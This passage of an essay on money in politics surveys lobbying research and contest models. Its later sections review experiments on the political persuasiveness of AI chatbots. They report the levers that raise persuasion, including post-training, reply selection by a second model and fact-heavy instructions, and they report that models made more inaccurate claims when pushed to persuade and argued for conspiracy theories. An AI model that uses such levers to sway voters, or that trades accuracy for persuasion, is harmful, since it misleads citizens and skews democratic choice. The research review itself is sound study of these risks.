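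Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to estimate the marginal return to lobbying directly. They needed a factor that affected how much a firm lobbied but not how much foreign profit it had to bring home. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had historically received the most money from the firm, reasoning that a firm with a conservative ally should need less lobbying to get a tax cut. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the famous figure.

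Even that figure is probably too high, since Chen and colleagues say their method gives an upper bound. A more basic problem is that the tax holiday was open to firms that had not lobbied for it. An extra million from one company could increase its savings only by making the law more generous or more likely to pass. Comparing companies under the same law cannot measure either effect. Because the benefits are shared, each firm also has a reason to let others pay for the lobbying, which may partly explain Tullock's puzzle.

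*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) avoids the problem of studying only a success by tracking 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, including those that were never enacted. Only 45 became law, and 72% never reached the House or Senate floor, so studies of how members vote miss them.

Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. Kang estimates that a group with no competition would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points, and that competing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to the group concerned. A 1.2-point change in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million, which justifies spending $3 million. The average return across the sector was 137% to 152%.

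Lobbying can be very profitable while having little effect on what becomes law, because the stakes are so large. If $3 million buys a change of about one percentage point, that explains much of why interest groups don't spend billions more.

However, we can't use Kang's figures to estimate what an extra dollar buys, because her model assumes that each group keeps spending until an extra dollar brings in one dollar of expected benefit. If that assumption is roughly right, well-funded lobbies already buy all the influence that is worth its current price, and they would buy more if it became cheaper or more effective. Kang also notes that lobbying may keep some policies off the agenda, which she cannot observe in her data.

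### Connections and expertise

Lobbyists offer their clients contacts, knowledge and labour. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimates the value of the contacts by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%, immediately and for the long term. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before, so the drop probably reflects the lost connection. The drop was larger when the senator was more senior. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the research, which found the same sharp fall after unexpected departures. That makes it less likely that lobbyists were winding down their work along with their former bosses.

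A 24% drop also leaves about three quarters of the revenue in place. Some of that may come from other contacts, but clients are evidently paying for more than access to one senator.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines what lobbyists do when the politicians they know switch committees in Congress. If a friendly lawmaker moves from the health committee to the defence committee, a lobbyist who mainly sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who mainly sells access to that lawmaker should take up defence. Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew.

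Expertise mattered too, and even politicians from the opposing party listened to some of the experts. Connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did. The 2011 version of the paper described the premium for connections as "considerably larger", which is a stronger claim, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

### Lobbying as free labour

Lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, whereas they should concentrate on undecided lawmakers if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff propose that lobbyists help lawmakers do more for causes they share. A lawmaker supports far more causes than she has the time and staff to pursue, so lobbyists give her research, draft text, speeches and information about how colleagues will vote.

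Suppose a lawmaker supports two bills, one on housing and one on solar power, and her office has 100 hours to spare. Each bill would take 60 hours, so she can pursue only one. A solar industry association then offers to do 40 hours of the work on the solar bill. Her office now needs only 20 hours for solar and 60 for housing, so she can pursue both. The association's help has changed which bills she works on, but not her views or how she would vote.

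The theory helps explain why so many studies find that money has no effect on votes. A subsidy would affect which bills a lawmaker drafts, how hard she negotiates and whether she attends committee meetings. An earlier study of three House committees, by Hall and Frank Wayman, found that contributions were associated with more active participation by members who already supported the donors' position.

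A subsidy can create unequal influence without bribery or persuasion. The solar bill moves forward because an industry can pay people to work on it, while an equally popular housing bill may have no such help. But a subsidy cannot help a group that has no allies in office. The theory also does little to explain why a lobbyist should lose a quarter of his revenue when a senator leaves office, unless the lobbyist's work is useful mainly to people who already trust him.

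### Whose preferences become policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure whether policy as a whole favours the rich, which studies of individual companies and bills cannot show. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected survey questions on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the views of people in the middle of the income distribution with those of people at the 90th percentile.

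Policy changes happened about 45% of the time when four in five affluent people supported them, and about 18% of the time when only one in five did. After accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, support among average citizens made almost no difference. Larcinese and Parmigiani say that several survey-based studies have found the same pattern.

Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the statistical method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens, because two sets of such similar opinions are hard to separate. Peter Enns pointed out that when the groups agree, average citizens get the policies they want even if politicians listen only to the affluent. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in the same data only 185 proposals on which the majorities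 of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way on 53% of them.

Gilens replied to Enns that getting your way by coincidence is not the same as having influence, since it lasts only while richer people agree with you. That is a fair point about power, but a 53% success rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that average citizens have no influence. The data are also a weak guide to the effects of concentrated wealth, because people at the 90th percentile are much closer to the middle than to the donors who fund super PACs.

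Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2024) look more directly at large donors in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*. The top 1% of donors supplied 7.4% of all electoral giving before the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United ruling and 20.1% after it. To see whether policy changed as well, the researchers matched a large national survey with votes in Congress from 2005 to 2019 and measured how often each lawmaker voted the way constituents at different income levels wanted.

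After the ruling, lawmakers' votes moved closer to the views of richer constituents. Agreement with the three highest income brackets rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and agreement with the three lowest fell by 4.2 points. The shift also appears in an analysis of only the bills on which majorities of rich and poor took opposite sides, so it does not depend on the overlap between their preferences that Gilens and his critics argued about. It occurred in both parties, was stronger on tax and spending bills, and came from lawmakers who received a larger share of their money from the biggest donors.

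This is the best evidence here that large donations affect policy overall, but it is not proof. The ruling applied to all of Congress at once, so there is no unaffected group of federal lawmakers for comparison. Many other things changed around 2010, including which party controlled the House and which bills came to a vote. Large donors also choose whom to support, and may have picked candidates who were already moving toward their positions. Babenko and colleagues do not try to establish whether the money bought favours or just gave rich people more chances to explain what they wanted.

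### What software could replace

Much of the work in a legislative subsidy is reading and writing. Lobbyists summarise bills, draft amendments, prepare talking points and estimate how a policy would affect a particular district. Software could do much of this cheaply. The saving would matter most to groups that cannot afford the work now, since a company with $500 million at stake can already pay for all the analysts it needs. In Kang's data, half of the 559 energy firms and associations that lobbied spent $160,000 or less over two years, while the top tenth spent about three quarters of the sector's $608 million.

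Cheap analysis therefore seems more likely to narrow the gap between rich and poor lobbies than to widen it if the poorer ones lack analysis, but often they lack access instead. Nothing in the CREDO experiment suggests that a better-written email would have brought more chiefs of staff to the meetings. Software also can't give a lobbyist ten years of working with a senator, or give an interest group the money to threaten to fund the senator's opponent.

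AI may make it harder for lawmakers to know whose analysis to trust. They can't check every figure they receive, and today a careful brief is some evidence that its author knows the subject. If anyone can produce one in minutes, lawmakers may rely more on people they already know, which would favour established lobbyists and their clients. They might instead use AI to do their own research, which would make outside help from any group less valuable.

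Lawmakers' own time would still be limited. In the example above, the lawmaker has to spend 20 hours on the solar bill even after the industry has done the rest, because she must negotiate with colleagues and attend committee meetings herself. If software did the drafting for both housing campaigners and the solar industry, the two would compete for her time, and donors already get lawmakers' time more easily.

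## What models of political competition predict when persuasion gets cheaper

Political spending usually meets an opponent, and the opponent can buy cheaper persuasion too. Economists study such rivalries with contest models, which are formulas that turn both sides' spending into each side's chance of winning. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock, the economist who wondered why there is so little money in politics:

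*A's chance of winning = (ax)^r ÷ ((ax)^r + (by)^r)*

Side A spends x and side B spends y. Their effectiveness, a and b, is how much persuasion each side gets per dollar, so halving the price of persuasion doubles effectiveness. The exponent r sets how slowly the returns to spending diminish. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that when r is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery whatever anyone spends, and when r is very high, the bigger spender is almost certain to win.

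### Ten dollars against one

Suppose A has 10 units of money, B has 1, each unit is equally effective for both, and r is 0.5. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so A's chance of winning is 3.16 ÷ (3.16 + 1), or 76%. A has ten times B's money but only about three times B's chance of winning. These numbers, including r = 0.5, are illustrative and not estimated from real elections.

| What changes | Effective resources, A against B | A's chance of winning |
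|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 against 1 | 76% |
| Both sides become twice as effective | 20 against 2 | 76% |
| Only A becomes twice as effective | 20 against 1 | 82% |
| Only B becomes twice as effective | 10 against 2 | 69% |
| r rises from 0.5 to 1 | 10 against 1 | 91% |
| Both sides get 5 free units | 15 against 6 | 61% |

In this model, equal improvements of any size cancel out, so A would stay at 76% even if the price of persuasion fell a thousandfold for both sides. Unequal access matters more, but doubling one side's effectiveness moves the result by only 6 or 7 points.

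Raising r helps the richer side a lot, even though both sides face the same r. If an AI system could find a good argument even for the voters who are hardest to win over, returns to spending would diminish more slowly, and the side with more money left to spend would gain more.

Free units have the opposite effect because they multiply B's resources by six and A's by only one and a half. Theorists call these units headstarts, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) sets out assumptions that justify adding them to a contest model. A free chatbot that drafts a few leaflets for anyone who asks is a headstart, while a paid service that halves the cost of every conversation raises the effectiveness of spending, which doesn't help the poorer side if its rival buys the service too.

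The rich side can also have a large advantage and still gain little from its next dollar. In the original example, one more unit of money raises A's chance of winning by 0.9 percentage points, while the same unit would raise B's by 6.9. When r is 1, A wins far more often, but its next unit adds slightly less than before, about 0.8 points, because its chance of winning is already so high.

### When nobody organises on the other side

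A company that wants an obscure tax break may have no organised opponent. Its main obstacle is indifference, since lawmakers have other priorities and most voters have never heard of the issue. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the model that fits this case, in which one contestant is "Nature", whose effort is fixed, and nothing changes if Nature wins.

If A has the same 10 units and faces inertia with a fixed strength of 10, with r still at 0.5, its chance of getting its way is 50%. That chance rises to 59% if A's persuasion becomes twice as effective and to 76% if it becomes ten times as effective, because inertia doesn't increase to offset the gain.

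If B returns with its 1 unit and a rival proposal, A succeeds 43% of the time, B succeeds 14% of the time, and the status quo remains the other 43%. Doubling effectiveness for both sides raises A's chance to 49% and B's to 16%, at the expense of the status quo. A's chance is still about three times B's, but A has gained 6 points and B only 2, so the gap has widened even though both have equal access to the better tools.

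### Does the ratio matter, or the gap?

The cancelling in the two-sided contest depends on an assumption in Tullock's formula, that only the ratio between the two sides' efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that uses the difference between them:

*A's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g × gap))*

The gap is A's effective resources minus B's, and g sets how strongly the result responds to it. With 10 units against 1, the gap is 9, and setting g to about 0.128 gives A the same 76% chance of winning as before. If both sides become twice as effective, the gap grows to 18 and A's chance rises to 91%. If both receive 5 free units, the gap and A's chance stay the same. The two formulas therefore disagree about whether a shared improvement helps the richer side and whether free capacity helps the poorer side.

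*Contest Success Functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives both formulas from sets of basic assumptions, so choosing between them requires evidence about politics. Under the ratio version, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends a dollar, which is an awkward result for elections. Hirshleifer thought the difference version suited contests with imperfect information and contests where the weaker side has a refuge. Loyal party voters are probably such a refuge.

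The television studies also support the difference version, at least over the range of spending they cover, because vote share rose almost in a straight line with a candidate's lead in ads. Over that range, an improvement in persuasion available to both sides increases the lead the richer side gets from its bigger budget. Once the richer side starts to run out of persuadable voters, further improvements mostly help the poorer side catch up.

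Cheaper persuasion therefore does not necessarily favour the rich. They gain most when they have tools their rivals lack, when many people are still open to persuasion, or when no organised opposition is arguing back.

### Budgets that respond

All of these calculations hold budgets fixed, but donors and parties can change their spending when the price changes. In *Technological change, campaign spending and polarization* (Balart, Casas and Troumpounis, 2022), two parties choose their policies and then their advertising. Some voters choose by policy, and the rest, called impressionable, respond to advertising according to Tullock's formula.

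If advertising becomes cheaper for both parties, each spends the same amount as before and buys more ads. At half the price, both air twice as many ads and split the impressionable voters in the same way. By contrast, a rise in r makes advertising more decisive, which tempts both parties to spend more, so they move their policies further apart. More people then vote on policy, which leaves fewer for the parties to win over with ads, so spending may rise or fall.

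The prediction about polarisation does not hold in every model. Balart and colleagues point out that an earlier model by Herrera and others, in which parties also care about policy for its own sake, predicts that better campaign technology brings parties closer together.

The model's result on unequal costs is more useful here. If one party pays half as much per ad as its rival, both still spend the same amount, but with r at 0.5 the party with cheaper ads wins 59% of the impressionable voters. The model assumes that neither party is ever short of money, so each spends until another dollar stops being worthwhile. That roughly fits a famous Senate race, where donors on both sides will usually match each other. It fits poorly when a tenants' group faces a property company, and concentrated wealth matters most in cases like this, where one side cannot raise the money it would like to spend.

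### Money and uninformed voters

Donors can also gain from cheaper persuasion even when it doesn't change who wins. In Baron's *Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters* (1994), candidates offer policies that benefit interest groups, collect contributions in return and spend the money on voters who don't know about the policies. Some informed voters leave because of the policies, so each candidate has to weigh that loss against the votes gained by spending the contributions.

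Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, derive the price of a policy concession in such a market. In their model, two parties each try to win as many seats as possible, and a lobby offers each party money that depends on the party's platform. A party accepts if campaigning with the money wins at least as many votes from uninformed voters as the concession loses among informed voters. The minimum price is therefore the number of informed votes lost multiplied by the cost of winning an uninformed vote through campaigning.

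For example, suppose a party would lose 20,000 informed votes by supporting a tax break, and campaigning wins votes at $200 each. The lobby has to give the party $4 million to make up the loss. If AI cuts the cost of winning a vote to $100, $2 million is enough. A lobby that values the tax break at $3 million, and expects the party to be able to pass it, would pay $2 million but not $4 million.

The lobby can make the same kind of offer to both parties. If it pays each party just enough to replace the votes lost by moving towards the lobby's position, the parties win the same shares of seats as they would without any money. Someone studying only the election results would conclude that the contributions had no effect, even though both platforms had moved. Better persuasion for both sides has no net effect in the ratio contest, but here it makes policy cheaper to buy while leaving seat shares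 unchanged.

The price also falls when more voters are uninformed, or when informed voters' ideologies vary so much that few would switch parties over a tax break. It rises when voters learn more about what the parties propose, so AI that helps them understand platforms would work against the lobby.

Grossman and Helpman also show that if every voter belonged to exactly one lobby, and informed voters were typical of the electorate, the lobbies' opposing demands would balance and the parties would choose the policies that were best for voters as a whole. Donors have an advantage because they are organised and most other people are not. AI could reduce that advantage by helping groups organise, for example by drafting emails to potential members, but drafting emails is probably not the hardest part of persuading people to pay dues.

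The model assumes that lobbies can make their offers understood and that everyone keeps their promises. It probably overstates how smoothly such deals work, since the measured link between contributions and votes in Congress is weak. It is mainly useful for showing that election results can miss part of what money buys.

### Elites that move the majority

The models discussed so far cover a single election or policy fight. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) examines how elites would shape public opinion over a longer period if AI made this cheap.

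In each period an elite wants one of two policies, and events decide which. It can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it, and success is worth an amount H. The elite can pay to shift public support, at a cost c that is convex, which means that moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. The reach of the elite is the largest shift worth paying for, the point at which the cost equals the benefit:

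*c(reach) = H*

Suppose shifting public opinion costs k times the square of the shift, with 10 points written as 0.10, and the policy the elite wants is worth H = 1 to it. When k is 100, the elite's reach, meaning the largest shift worth paying for, is 10 points, because 100 × 0.10² = 1. When k falls by three quarters, to 25, the reach doubles to 20 points. If 35% of the public supports the policy, it needs another 15 points to reach 50%. Those points cost 2.25 when k is 100, which is more than the policy is worth, but only 0.56 when k is 25.

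An elite without a rival tends to push opinion towards an even split, sometimes even when the majority already agrees with it, because a small shift can then produce a majority either way. Suppose 58% support the policy the elite wants today, but there is a 50% chance that it will want the opposite next time. It could wait, and pay for an 8-point shift only if it does want the opposite. But with convex costs, two small shifts cost less than one large one, so the elite does better to move opinion to about 55% now and the rest of the way later if necessary. With k at 25, this cuts the total expected cost from 0.080 to 0.053.

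Kunievsky also proves that cheaper persuasion makes each step towards the even split at least as large. But the proof holds the value of the elite's future position fixed, whereas cheaper persuasion would also make future shifts cheaper and so make the insurance less valuable. In the 58% example these effects cancel, and the best step is the same whether k is 100 or 25. Lower costs matter more because they widen the range of starting opinions at which the elite intervenes, and in Kunievsky's numerical solutions that range becomes much wider.

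The results change when two elites alternate in power and always want opposite policies. If the first leaves opinion close to 50%, the second can easily overturn the majority. The first may therefore push support just beyond its rival's reach, to what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" position. The lock is partial because the first elite may later want the other policy.

In one example, an elite's policy has 55% support, and there is a 50% chance that the elite will still want it next period. When k is 100, a rival can move opinion by up to 10 points, so the elite needs 60% support to lock the policy in. Reaching 60% costs 0.25 and brings an expected future benefit of 0.50 (ignoring any discount for delay), so it is worthwhile. When k is 25, the rival can move opinion by up to 20 points, and a lock requires 70% support. That would cost 0.56, more than the expected benefit, so the elite leaves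 opinion where it is. Cheaper persuasion makes the lock too expensive because it extends the rival's reach. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, low costs lead both elites towards an even split because neither can deter the other.

Kunievsky gives both elites the same persuasion costs, so the model doesn't directly cover unequal wealth. Suppose instead that the cost parameter k is 25 for a rich elite and 100 for a poorer one. The rich elite can then lock its rival out by raising support for its policy from 55% to 60%, at a cost of 0.06. The poorer elite, also starting with 55% support for its own policy, would have to reach 70% to lock out the rich one, at a cost of 2.25, more than twice what the policy is worth. So although cheap persuasion makes majorities easier to overturn when both elites have equal access to it, unequal access could let the rich entrench theirs.

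Polarisation in this model means only that the public is evenly divided, and the two halves need not dislike each other. Other definitions can reverse the conclusion. In *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model* (2025), heavy campaign spending can polarise the electorate in a way that opponents find hard to reverse. A dominant candidate in a partisan district gains from the division that Kunievsky's competing elites sometimes try to avoid.

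### How realistic the assumptions are

The single elite in Kunievsky's model has one aim at a time. This may fit a government that controls the media, but it fits rich Americans poorly, because they fund both parties and often oppose one another. They may still act together on some issues, such as taxes on large fortunes, and cheap persuasion would help the wealthy as a group most on those issues.

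The models also assume that paid messages reliably reach their audience. A chatbot can only persuade people who agree to talk to it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difficulty. In the invented texting campaign from the first section, replacing staff with AI cut the cost of each conversation from $30 to $10.10. If k fell in the same proportion, an elite's reach would grow from 10 points to about 17. Making the AI free would then add less than a tenth of a point, since getting a reply would still cost $10.

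Citizens in these models don't learn to ignore the messages, start their own campaigns or change their minds again after an elite has moved them. The last assumption matters most for Kunievsky's results, which depend on opinion staying where the elite leaves it. The effect of Rick Perry's television ads in Texas was gone within a week. A shift that fades so quickly can still win a vote held the next day, but it provides no insurance and cannot constrain a rival who takes power years later. Elites would have to keep paying to hold opinion in place, which would favour whoever could afford to continue.

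## Experiments on how strongly AI persuades

Contest models rest on an assumption about how much persuasion each side gets for its money. Experiments can measure part of this by testing how far a conversation with a chatbot shifts participants' views. Most are survey experiments in which researchers pay people online to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something non-political or does an unrelated task, and the difference between the groups is the persuasion effect.

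An average shift of 10 points on this scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show that 10% of people changed sides. Some experiments instead count how many people end up supporting a policy, so their results aren't directly comparable with these.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can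 effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports the shift towards Trump as more than two points.

In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the biggest shift was among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author of the research, said that about one in 25 respondents in the US and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing their voting intention.

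Human campaigners are also more persuasive on ballot measures than in general elections, and the same seems to be true of AI. A rich donor could therefore expect chatbots to shift opinion more on an obscure policy than on a presidential race.

Participants knew the bot would try to persuade them. That probably didn't inflate the results, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent makes a chatbot less persuasive.

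### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

AIhub reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of ads that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Those ads had different audiences, so the comparison is loose. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested ads and chatbots in the same experiment. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour, and others discussed the question with one of four AI models. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

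The chatbots also did better than an ad when they argued against a $15 minimum wage, raising opposition by 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for the ad. The evidence for this comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead took the ad's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

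In 2025 Chen, Kalla and others found no significant difference in persuasiveness between ads and Claude 3.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. That result does not hold for newer models.

However, these effects are measured per person rather than per minute of attention. The ad took a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges and probably took several minutes. A campaign can also pay to show an ad to a television audience, but it can't buy a voter's willingness to type seven replies. If attention is the scarce resource, the ad may still be the better purchase.

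In a second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. All four models moved more people towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. If the models caused this difference, businesses opposing a higher minimum wage would gain less from using them than unions would. But the researchers could not assign people's starting views at random, and conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be easier to persuade.

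### Chatbots against skilled people

Rich campaigns can also hire better persuaders than their rivals. To find out how much this helps, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled and prepared people. In their three experiments on attitudes, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The top performer in each expert group won £1,000.

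| Human persuaders | Basic pay per hour | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

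The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human had a higher estimated persuasive effect than the AI average.

The canvassers cost more than four times as much per hour as the debaters but were slightly less persuasive. Using a champion instead of an ordinary person added less than four points, while using a chatbot added about eight. In text conversations, a poorly funded group with a good chatbot could now match or beat the best persuaders a rich rival can hire.

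### When the AI has to type like a human

In those conversations, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers think the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more facts. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of words did. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that convinces the person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

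*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, supports the idea that facts matter to persuasion, but not that length does. Stopping the chatbot from using evidence sharply reduced its effect, whereas asking for concise replies roughly halved their length with no detectable loss of persuasion. The human-speed test shortened replies much more, to less than a fifth of their normal length, and also slowed them. Replies may have to be shortened by a lot before they become less persuasive.

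Any chatbot can write quickly, so a campaign doesn't need the most expensive one to get this advantage. But a campaign that sends short text messages or makes phone calls cannot deliver 294 words in a second, so its AI might do no better than a skilled human, though it would still be cheaper.

### Expensive models and cheap ones

If larger models were much more persuasive, whoever could afford the largest would have a clear advantage. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tests for this pattern. The researchers tried 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The average effect was about 9 points, and the table shows how much different changes added.

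| Change | Gain in persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points (predicted) |
| A hundred times more | 3.2 points (predicted) |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
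| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness seems to come from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training. That difference was larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. When the researchers combined the best model, instructions and training, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

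Choosing the right model still helps. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the views of 18.7% of people, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8% for xAI's Grok 4. The estimates overlap, but the ranking was similar in their earlier experiment. In the contest model from the previous section, a side with ten times its rival's money wins 76% of the time. If it also used the most persuasive of these four models while its rival used the least persuasive, its win rate would rise to about 80%. All four were commercial products, though, so the rival could have switched to a more persuasive one.

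The instructions mattered as much as the model. Telling GPT-5 to focus on information, the most persuasive approach in the *Science* study, cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. An earlier GPT model had also done worse with these instructions, though they seemed to help Claude slightly. A campaign that followed the published advice with GPT-5 could lose nearly half its chatbot's persuasive effect without noticing.

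Testing would catch that mistake, but it costs money. A campaign that can afford a few thousand paid conversations can find the best combination of model and instructions for its own issue, while a poorer rival has to guess or rely on published research about older models. Being able to pay for testing may give the rich a bigger advantage than access to the models themselves.

### Could a small group train its own persuader?

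A group with little money could probably build a persuasive AI system if someone else had already done the expensive training. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, and added a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would shift opinion most. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They suggest that powerful actors could gain from privileged access to better training methods, but also that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems without the safeguards of commercial ones.

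Training the second model required 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured changes in belief. A tenants' group could run the finished system but could hardly pay for the data. Everyone could use such a system if a university or a volunteer published it, but if a political consultancy kept it private, only clients who could pay would have the advantage.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study, with 835 participants and another version of the same open model. Training the model on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than those from the previous training stage. Further training on which arguments people found stronger did not make its texts any more persuasive.

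This is encouraging for small teams, which can clearly alter a model's persuasiveness, but the published evidence doesn't yet give them a reliable method. Participants here read texts instead of conversing, and GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which conflicts with other experiments. The *Science* study also found that imitating successful conversations, the method closest to the one that worked here, didn't increase persuasiveness.

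### Personal data adds little

Rich campaigns often know more about voters than their rivals do because they can buy detailed records. If AI could cheaply turn those records into a perfect argument for each voter, the records would be far more valuable.

Most of the evidence suggests that tailoring AI messages to individuals adds little to their persuasiveness. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive overall than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. The much larger *Science* study found a benefit, but it averaged less than half a point and never exceeded one point with any method. Some of those methods used nine pieces of demographic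 and political information, as well as the person's own explanation of their opinion.

The main contrary result comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others with 900 participants. As Dalmiere and colleagues summarise it, GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data. That comparison changes both the persuader and the access to personal data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the data.

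Tailoring can also backfire if the personal details are wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals with the wrong details did worse than generic ones in both. A campaign with out-of-date records might do better with generic appeals.

Campaigns can still use voter records to choose whom to contact, and the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's experiments gained votes that way. But once a conversation has started, a poorer group without such records is at very little disadvantage.

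### Does the truth get in the way?

If chatbots are less persuasive when the facts are against them, that would limit which positions money could buy support for. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When they told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

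The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was not more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. In the experiments with expert humans, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had lied.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Almost all the theories were false. The ordinary version of the model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against. The one-point difference between the sizes of these effects could easily be due to chance.

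Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had nearly two thirds of its earlier effect, largely because it selected suggestive facts and left out the context.

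Selective use of facts is normal in politics. An industry that wants a tax break can usually find true things to say about jobs and investment, so a rule against false claims would barely affect it. Such a rule would restrict people who promote conspiracy theories more.

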